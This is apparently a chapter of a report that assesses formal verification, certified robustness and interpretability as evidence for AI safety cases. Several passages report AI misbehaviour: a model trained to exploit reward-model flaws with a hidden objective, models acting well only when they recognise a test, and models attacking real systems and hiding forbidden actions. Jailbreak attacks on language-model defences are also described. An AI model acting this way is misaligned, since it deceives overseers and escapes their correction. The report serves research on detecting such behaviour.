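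Other researchers are looking for different kinds of guarantee. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to put a reliable limit on the probability of a rare unsafe output, rather than prove that none exists. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes studying language models through simpler mathematical machines whose abilities are well understood. A safety case based on either approach could not claim that the model never behaves in a given way.

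### The specification problem

A faster verifier would still need X and P. Both are easy to write for ACAS Xu, because distance, angle and speed are numbers. They are harder to write for the cart, whose manufacturer can define sensor noise as a small change to each pixel but cannot write down the set of all pictures that show a person within three metres.

One way around this is to train a second network that generates images from a few numbers. Researchers did this for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. Their generator took the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for variations in the surroundings. They joined it to the steering network and verified the two as a single network. The proof covers every image the generator can produce, so its value depends on how well those images represent a real taxiway.

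For language models, the property to be proved is hard to specify, as is the set of inputs it should hold for. No one knows how to write "not harmful" as a condition on a model's output, because the same sentence can be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. A nurse and a poisoner may both ask for the lethal dose of a drug. A list of forbidden words would miss dangerous advice that uses none of them. If a developer trained a second network to judge the answers, the proof would show only that this network rates every answer as harmless, and its ratings can be wrong.

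The competition's sentence benchmark grew out of concerns that chatbots might give harmful medical advice or might not admit to being machines, but the property it checks is much narrower. The designers took sentences from two collections on these subjects and produced variations on each, such as misspellings and paraphrases. A language model converted every sentence into a list of 30 numbers. For each original sentence, the designers drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained all its variations. The property to be verified, P, is that a small network puts every point in the box into the correct one of two classes.

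A proof therefore covers a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, which could serve as a filter in front of a chatbot, but does not cover the chatbot's own answers. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and an unusual paraphrase could fall outside it. Even on this smaller problem, the winning verifier found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes.

### What researchers expected, and the verdicts

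The best-known early statements about verifying AI were research agendas without deadlines. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for research on robust and beneficial AI. In the accompanying paper, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark argued that it should be possible to verify the designs of AI systems, particularly those built from separate components. Neural networks do not divide neatly into such components.

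*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, set the goal of AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness and listed specification among the main obstacles. In a 2017 blog post, Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot argued for verification on the grounds that testing cannot give guarantees against an attacker who chooses inputs nobody has tested. Katz and colleagues set out more specific plans that year to handle larger networks and more types of layer, and to give better guarantees that the proofs were sound.

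DARPA, the US military's research agency, came closer to a dated promise when it announced its Assured Autonomy programme in 2017, which it planned to run for about four years. The programme aimed to provide continual assurance, during design and in operation, for machines with learned components, such as self-driving vehicles. It also helped fund the work on the verification competition. The table's score covers only the part of the programme's goal that concerned proofs during design, with 2022 as the due date.

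| Statement | Type and date due | Small example | Systems in real use | Good enough to carry a safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agendas, 2015–2017 | Goals, no date | Delivered | Delivered in narrower form | Not delivered for systems with cameras or language |
| Reluplex team's plans, 2017 | Goals, no date | Delivered | Delivered in narrower form: larger networks and more layer types, but only limited properties | Not delivered: tools still make errors, and the competition does not yet require checkable proofs |
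| DARPA's Assured Autonomy, 2017 | Goal, about 2022 | On time | Delivered in narrower form | Late |

The last verdict is based on the state of the field in 2026, when Ladner and colleagues still called neural network verification "an open problem". DARPA's programme was about physical machines, so it would be unfair to count the lack of proofs about language models against it. A manufacturer may already be able to get a useful proof for a small controller with a few numerical inputs.

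The undated goals can't be counted as on time or late, so they are excluded from the base rate. Formal verification therefore has only one dated entry here, despite more than a decade of public optimism. A safety plan that cites one of the early agendas as evidence that proofs will soon be ready relies on a deadline that the agenda does not contain.

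## Certified robustness against adversarial inputs

Researchers turned to certified robustness, a proof that small alterations to an input cannot change a network's answer, because stronger attacks kept breaking published defences against adversarial inputs.

### How small changes fool a network

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described adversarial inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known example a year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence.

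Their explanation was that many tiny changes add up. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 colour values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a unit multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. Changing one value by 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, moves the unit's total by only 0.003. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every value with a positive weight by that amount and lower all the others by the same amount, which moves the total by 9.6.

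To attack a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient, which shows how a small change in each input value would affect the network's error. The attacker takes many small steps in the direction that most increases the error, keeping every value within the limit. Madry, Makelov and colleagues used this attack as a defence in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Their method, adversarial training, runs this attack throughout the network's training and teaches it the right answer for each altered picture. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, their network labels 87 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but only 44 per cent when an attacker can change each value by up to 8/255.

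### The cycle of broken defences

Many other defences protected only against particular attacks. One popular approach was to add a step that made the gradient useless, such as rounding the colour values or resizing the picture at random. The network still made errors on altered pictures, but the usual attacks could no longer find them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, by replacing the added step with a smooth approximation or by averaging over the randomness.

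Later researchers knew about this problem and designed attacks against their own defences before publishing, but this did not help much. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve recent language model defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

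RobustBench tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers the score if somebody finds a stronger attack. A network from 2021 scored 71 per cent under AutoAttack but 64 per cent under an attack transferred from a related network. Two defences published at major conferences in 2019 and 2020 score less than 0.3 per cent, about the same as an undefended network. RobustBench's maintainers explain in its documentation that it is often unclear whether a defence improves robustness or only makes some attacks fail.

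All of these scores measure empirical robustness, the share of inputs on which a model withstands the attacks tried so far. A certificate covers every attack within its stated limit, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Training a network to be provable

The interval and linear bounds that verifiers use are usually too loose to prove anything about an ordinary network. Certified training makes tight bounds part of the training objective.

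Suppose a training picture shows a cat. For all alterations up to the limit, the bounds place the network's score for "cat" between 3.0 and 5.0 and its score for "dog" between 1.0 and 3.5. These ranges overlap, so the dog score might exceed the cat score and the proof fails. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to separate them. If the "cat" score never falls below 3.4 and the "dog" score never rises above 3.2, no permitted alteration can make the network choose "dog".

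Networks whose weights give tight bounds are often poor at recognising images. One network on RobustBench, which has a proof for changes of up to 8/255, labels only 45 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and the proof covers 32.2 per cent of all test images. Its accuracy under the best known attack is 32.6 per cent, so a better proof technique could add at most 0.4 percentage points to the proven figure, and any larger gain has to come from a better network.

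Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) that training with loose interval bounds often produces better networks than training with tighter ones. Tighter bounds can change abruptly as the weights change, which makes it harder for the training algorithm to improve them.

### Randomized smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) built on earlier work by others. Their method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, has the network label each one, and returns the most common label. It needs only the network's outputs, so it works with networks far too large for the usual bounds.

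Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label, and pB an upper bound on the probability of any other label. The answer cannot change if the attacker's alteration is shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 99 per cent of the area under the curve lies to the left of 2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. The length of an alteration here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

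The formula works because an alteration only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the shifted cloud overlaps with the old one. In the worst case, an alteration of length r reduces the probability of the top label to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), where Φ converts a position on the curve back into a probability. In the example, an alteration of length 0.5 can reduce it from 0.99 to Φ(1.33), or about 0.91. Any other label has a probability of at most 0.09, so the answer stays the same. At a length of 1.16, both probabilities can reach 0.5, so the guarantee no longer holds.

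Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. They accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance that a certificate would be wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the sample only shows that pA is at least about 0.99993. This limits R to about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in the example. More noise raises the limit but makes pictures harder to recognise.

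The same R also gives less protection as pictures get larger. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, an alteration of length 1.16 changes each colour value by about 5 of its 255 steps. Networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of object, typically read about 150,000 values per picture, so the same alteration would change each value by less than one step. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), Kumar, Levine and colleagues proved a general limit on smoothing methods of this kind when the attacker can change every value a little.

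### Certified accuracy since 2018

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no permitted alteration changes the label. The table gives the best results on CIFAR-10 up to each year, in per cent. The certified columns include only methods that calculate bounds. The last two columns describe the network with the best empirical robustness.

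| Year | Certified, 2/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Empirical robustness, 8/255 | Ordinary accuracy of the same network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 54 | 22 | 44 | 87 |
| 2019 | 54 | 32 | 60 | 90 |
| 2020 | 60.5 | 33 | 66 | 91 |
| 2021 | 60.5 | 35 | 67 | 92 |
| 2022 | 60.5 | 40 | 67 | 92 |
| 2023 | 63 | 40 | 71 | 93 |
| 2024 | 63 | 42 | 74 | 94 |
| 2025 | 64 | 42 | 75 | 96 |

*Scaling Provable Adversarial Defenses*, by Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, began the series of certified results. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues then made the largest single gain for changes up to 8/255 by training with simple interval bounds. In 2022, Bohang Zhang and colleagues reached 40 per cent certified accuracy with units that measure distances instead of adding up weighted inputs. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues reached 42 per cent by adding synthetic training images.

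For changes up to 2/255, Balunović and Vechev combined attacks and proofs during training to reach 60.5 per cent. The 2025 figure comes from *CTBench*, in which Mao, Balauca and Vechev tuned older and newer methods with equal care. Nearly all the methods improved on their published results, and the newer ones lost much of their apparent advantage. Smoothing had already done better in 2019, when Salman, Li and colleagues certified 68 per cent at 2/255, but they used extra training data, and their guarantee allows a small chance of error.

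Certified accuracy at 8/255 rose by about 10 points between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, it would reach 75 per cent, the best network's current accuracy against known attacks, in about 2045. A new idea could make this estimate far too pessimistic, but a safety plan based on having such proofs in two years depends on someone finding that idea.

Empirical robustness has grown mainly through more data and computing power. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, and RobustBench's top entry also used 300 million generated ones. The 2025 result comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues. In one experiment, their robust accuracy was 57 per cent with only real training pictures and 74 per cent when nine-tenths were generated. Their final score was 75 per cent under AutoAttack. A competing RobustBench entry also scored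 75 per cent under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced it to 73.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of pictures for alterations of length up to 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71 per cent in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using an existing image generator to remove the noise before an existing classifier labelled the picture. The best empirical result, from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), also happens to be about 71 per cent. That paper used about a billion web images and beat the previous record by 11.4 points. However, its result covers changes of up to 4/255 in every pixel value, which can add up to an alteration twelve times as long as those Carlini and colleagues certified.

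### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks seldom state how much better an undefended network would do on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust networks with undefended ones. On CIFAR-10, networks defended against perturbations of up to 8/255 were on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended network, which labels 99.5 per cent of pictures correctly. Part of the difference comes from weaker network designs. Compared with undefended networks of the same or a similar design, robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

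RobustBench's top network gets 6.3 per cent of unaltered pictures wrong, against 0.5 per cent for the best undefended network. Under attack it gets 26 per cent wrong, while an undefended network gets nearly every picture wrong. At these rates, the robust network makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 7 per cent of the pictures.

That calculation treats all errors alike, whereas an attacker will choose the pictures where an error does the most harm. Deliberate attacks on the warehouse cart may be very rare, though. Installing a robust network to support the step about dust and noise could weaken the step about recognising people in clear pictures, so a reviewer should ask for both accuracies.

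### A forecast with a score

Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned one of the few robustness forecasts precise enough to score. In August 2021, Steinhardt's group launched a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants gave probability distributions for the best results on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Prizes totalled $5,000 per benchmark. One benchmark was accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, which measures empirical robustness, not certified accuracy.

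The forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 70.4 per cent. The result was 66.6 per cent, a record set in March 2021 that nobody had improved on since the contest began. This was within the forecasters' 90 per cent range, and one such miss is weak evidence that they were overconfident. They were much further off on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, where they expected 12.7 per cent and the best model reached 50.3 per cent.

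The first network to exceed 70.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 appeared in February 2023, about eight months later than forecast. Steinhardt's 2023 follow-up scored only the forecasts for MATH and for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. The later robustness forecasts can be scored against results of 70.7 per cent for June 2023 and 73.7 per cent for June 2024. The June 2025 result is 75.0 per cent if the scorer accepts the figure from Wu and colleagues, or still 73.7 per cent if only RobustBench entries count.

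Scores on this benchmark may also level off below 100 per cent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who built the top entry on RobustBench, estimated in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that both networks and people would plateau near 90 per cent. Some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

### Google's challenge and DARPA's programme

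In 2018 Brown, Carlini and colleagues at Google and elsewhere tried to move the field beyond tiny changes to inputs. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* proposed a contest in which defenders would build a classifier to distinguish birds from bicycles, and attackers could submit any picture as long as human judges agreed on what it showed. A single confident mistake would count as a successful attack. The organisers planned a warm-up against known attacks, followed by a contest with prizes. The warm-up drew entries, but no one appears to have won the main contest.

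DARPA announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019 and chose the research teams in 2020 for about four years of work. GARD aimed to develop a theory of what makes a learned system defensible, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and realistic ways to test those defences. It was meant to cover both physical and digital attacks, and sound and video as well as still images.

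GARD's most visible products were testing tools, including Armory, a platform for running standard evaluations, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that IBM had started and then extended with DARPA's support. By 2024 DARPA was passing results to the Pentagon's office for digital technology and AI. It then started SABER, a programme to build a team that attacks military AI systems to find their weaknesses. This work is useful for measuring vulnerability, but it does not guarantee that a system has none.

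Researchers have obtained guarantees against one kind of physical attack, a printed sticker placed somewhere in the scene. In *PatchCleanser* (2021), Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal mask parts of the picture so that at least one mask position hides the whole sticker. If the classifier gives the right label for every pair of mask positions, their procedure provably returns that label wherever the sticker is. On ImageNet they certified 62 per cent of pictures against a square sticker covering 2 per cent of the image, with 84 per cent accuracy on pictures without a sticker. The proof assumes a limit on the sticker's size, so it does not cover an attacker who prints a larger one.

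### Why these guarantees say little about language models

A certificate for an image depends on a measure of distance under which nearby inputs should get the same answer. Text has no equally good measure. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase can change every word but keep the meaning. People who get past a chatbot's safety training often rewrite the request completely or spread it over several messages, so their inputs are far from the original. A chatbot also writes free text, which can vary in many harmless ways, so requiring the same answer would be too strict.

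Researchers have certified narrow claims about text. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues used interval bounds to train classifiers that tolerate swaps from a fixed list of similar words. Their film-review classifier kept about 75 per cent accuracy under such swaps. The guarantee doesn't cover reordered sentences or words missing from the list.

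*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the problem of chatbot safety. Some attacks append a string of nonsense to a harmful request so that a safety filter no longer flags it. The paper's method, erase-and-check, deletes the last word fragment, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and runs the filter on every version. If the filter flags any version, the system refuses the request. When the nonsense is no longer than the limit, one of the versions is the original request, so the method is certain to catch the attack if the filter flags the original.

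The guarantee depends on how well the filter detects harmful requests. It doesn't protect against an attacker who rewords a request so that the filter misses it even without any nonsense attached. The filter can also flag harmless requests, because "How do I kill a frozen program?" contains the shorter text "How do I kill". If the attacker can insert nonsense anywhere, the filter has to check many more versions of each request. For a request of 100 fragments with up to three inserted in unknown places, it has to check more than 166,000.

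*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes progress on adversarial robustness as modest despite years of attention. It says even superintelligent systems might stay vulnerable, and favours alignment methods that would still work if the models involved can be fooled. In a safety case, that would mean limiting the harm a fooled model can do, so that the argument does not need a proof of robustness.

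### How the promises scored

| Statement | Type and date due | Small example | Systems in real use | Good enough to carry a safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's challenge, 2018 | Goal, no date | Not delivered: no known winner | Outside the contest | Outside the contest |
| DARPA's GARD, 2019 | Goal, about 2024 | On time | Delivered in narrower form: mostly tools for testing | Late |
| Hypermind forecast of 70.4% on CIFAR-10 | Forecast, June 2022 | Late, by about eight months | Outside the forecast | Outside the forecast |

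Only GARD belongs in the base rate for promised methods, because Google's challenge had no deadline and the Hypermind forecast was about a benchmark score. GARD's rating of "late" depends on reading the word "guaranteeing" in its name literally. A scorer who read the programme as promising better defences and better tests could reasonably rate it "on time".

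## Interpretability

Interpretability researchers hope to support claims that nobody can specify precisely enough to prove, such as that a model does not deceive its users. The field's first large promise with a target date was more modest and concerned explanations of individual decisions.

### Explaining one decision at a time

DARPA announced its Explainable AI programme (XAI) in 2016, and research teams worked on it from 2017 to 2021. They aimed to build models that were easier to understand but just as accurate, and to produce explanations that would help users understand AI systems, trust them to the right degree and manage them. Some teams worked on tools for analysts who sort through data such as video, and others worked on explaining the choices of autonomous machines.

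A saliency map, a common way to explain an image classifier's answer, highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. The simplest maps use the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the score for a label such as "person". The more the score would change, the brighter the pixel appears on the map. Other methods adjust this calculation to get a cleaner picture.

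In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroyed the network's ability to recognise anything, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed completely. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly did. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without using the classifier.

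The manufacturer of the warehouse cart might submit a map of this kind, with a worker's outline highlighted, as evidence that the network responds to people. But the outline might be highlighted just as strongly for a network that cannot recognise anyone.

DARPA's retrospective on the programme, by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), reports that about 12,700 people took part in the teams' user studies. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of reading an explanation could make performance worse. Gunning and colleagues found no universal solution, because different users and tasks need different explanations. The programme also produced a public toolkit of methods. The user studies are weak evidence for a safety case, because people can like an explanation,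 and even work better with it, when it does not describe what the network did.

### Why single neurons were hard to read

Mechanistic interpretability, a more ambitious line of research, tries to recover the procedure a network has learned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions.

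The single unit, or neuron, is the obvious part to study first. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recounts how researchers studying image networks found neurons that responded to cars and others that responded to wheels. They could see that the car neuron responded to wheels at the bottom of the car. When Anthropic's researchers began studying language models in 2021, they found a few such neurons, but most seemed to respond to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas.

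The leading explanation was superposition, which means that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them. Two neurons can hold three concepts, for example "dog", "tax" and "Tuesday", if each concept is an arrow and the arrows point 120 degrees apart:

- dog = (1, 0)
- tax = (−0.5, 0.87)
- Tuesday = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two neurons' outputs by the matching numbers in that concept's arrow and adds the results. When the text is about a dog, the neurons output (1, 0). The check gives 1 for "dog" and −0.5 for the other two concepts, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero. The scheme works well as long as concepts rarely appear together. If the text is about a tax on dogs, the outputs are (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for "dog" and "tax" each give only 0.5. Somebody who looked at the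 first neuron alone would see it rise for dogs and fall for taxes and Tuesdays, for no obvious reason.

#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to separate such mixtures. It takes a layer's activations, the list of numbers x that the layer's neurons output, and rebuilds them from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions d₁ to dₘ:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

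Here b is a constant, and each f, which cannot be negative, is the strength of one direction. Training looks for a dictionary that makes the following total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared term measures how much the rebuilt activations differ from the real ones. The other term adds a penalty, weighted by λ, for every direction in use, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few. Given enough examples from the two neurons above, it should find the three arrows. Researchers call such directions features and label each one based on the passages that activate it most strongly, often using an AI model to read them.

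The sparsity penalty also causes errors. With λ = 0.1 and b = 0, the best description of a pure "dog" input has a strength of 0.95 rather than 1, because the last 0.05 would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error. In a real network such errors add up, and the dictionary misses some concepts. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the dictionary covered at most about 3 per cent of the model's concepts.

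Researchers can also strengthen a feature and see how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic strengthened a feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge", the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature is related to the bridge, but it doesn't show that the label covers everything the feature does.

Accurate reconstruction is weaker evidence than it seems that a sparse autoencoder has found the true features in its data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

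### Circuits, probes and translations into text

A list of features does not show how a model uses them, so researchers look for circuits, which are groups of features that pass information to one another. Amodei gives the example of a model naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tested this circuit in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by replacing the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

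Probes are much simpler. To build one, a researcher collects a model's activations x on examples with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests, and finds weights w and a constant c so that w·x + c is positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones. The probe needs only one multiplication per number in x, so running it takes very little compute. It can detect only the concept that the researcher chose, though, and a high score does not show that the model uses the information. Researchers can build a steering vector in a similar way, by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another. Adding the vector to the model's activations as it runs, or subtracting it from them, can change the model's behaviour.

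A newer method describes activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both are trained to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original. The idea is that the second copy can only rebuild the activation if the description contains real information about it.

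Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Some mentioned a user's likely occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. But training doesn't directly reward a description for being true or readable. A false sentence could remain if it helps the second copy rebuild the numbers, so an investigator has to confirm important findings by other means, as the researchers did.

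### Tests of practical use

#### Finding a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere ran the best-known test of whether interpretability tools help an investigator. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), they gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it.

The researchers set out to train the model to please reward models, the automated graders that developers use during training, even when users would be worse off. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 flaws in these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of the flaws, but not all. The model also exploited the flaws they had left out, which suggested that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

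The teams knew that the model had a worrying objective and had three days to find out what it was. Three teams could inspect the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed. The successful teams combined techniques including sparse autoencoders, conversations designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data.

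The result does not show how much interpretability contributed, because the teams with access to the weights also had the documents that described the flaws. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary semantic search of the training data was a strong alternative to a search with autoencoder features. A developer investigating a real model may have no documents that reveal its flaws. The exercise also had only one hidden objective, so it cannot give a detection rate for hidden problems in general.

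Natural language autoencoders address part of this weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave them to AI agents that had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. These agents did better than agents with other tools and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the same method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

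#### Detecting something already known

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then tested them on the practical problem of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt missing from the training examples (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). The team expected autoencoder features to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a clean feature for "harmful" should not depend on accidental details of the examples.

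Ordinary linear probes, which use all of a layer's activations, were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted them well but did clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it was given the autoencoder's reconstructed activations instead of the originals, so the autoencoder had lost some of the information the probe used, which probably explains the gap.

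Kantamneni and Engels (2025) looked for conditions that might favour the autoencoders. Across 113 datasets, they tested probes with very few training examples, imbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Simple methods did as well or better. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a later account of the project, describes how promising results repeatedly vanished once the researchers tried hard to find a strong simple alternative. A reviewer who reads that an interpretability tool detected a problem should therefore ask what the simplest competing method detected.

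#### Repairing a broken test

One of the most useful results came from a very simple tool, a steering vector. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, but the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and one a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations. Misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8 per cent, according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Sparse autoencoders did no better on this task.

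Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, sees a pattern in these results. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler tools beat them when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Safety cases need tools for both tasks. A developer can train a probe for each known danger, but a claim that a model has no hidden objective also covers objectives nobody has imagined, and no current discovery tool is guaranteed to find everything.

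### Two teams change course

By the time of Nanda's talk, the Google DeepMind team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, tries the simplest methods first, and measures its progress on tasks possible with current models, such as extracting a secret that other researchers have trained into a model.

The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress on the ambitious approach. Autoencoders still made substantial errors, with no sign of these going away. Networks can also compensate when a researcher switches off a part, so the experiment may not reveal what that part normally does. The behaviour that worries developers now often unfolds over long chains of reasoning and many uses of outside tools, while most existing techniques suit short passages of text.

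Google DeepMind described complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and argued that partial understanding had already proved useful. It did not claim that complete reverse-engineering was impossible or that everybody should stop trying. The team also had better material to study than before, because newer models show more of the behaviors that worry safety researchers, such as acting differently when tested.

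Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction a year later, on 3 December 2026. Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but puts more weight on immediate safety needs. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so Anthropic wants monitors that can read their internal activity. The team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science.

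Useless tools were not the reason either team stopped, and both teams say they now contribute more to safety. Still, a 2024 safety plan that relied on a complete explanation of a model's mechanisms would have lost the main research programmes at two of the companies most likely to produce one.

### Evidence that neurons are easier to read

Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, several researchers argued that the field had a bad reason for losing confidence in complete explanations. Nick Cammarata, who helped discover some of the original evidence for superposition, now says in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that he and others misread that evidence.

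The evidence included a 2014 image network called InceptionV1, whose last layer contained almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata retrained versions of it with later design improvements that help deep networks learn. In versions with the same size and training data as the original, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, so that one neuron might respond to many kinds of car. Superposition would instead predict neurons that mix unrelated things.

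Cammarata explains many apparently mixed neurons as growing by association. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the final neuron would think it had two unrelated functions.

In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. For Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model whose weights are public, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons now have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related ones, with 2 to 4 per cent not yet understood. The estimate counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. It comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations are included.

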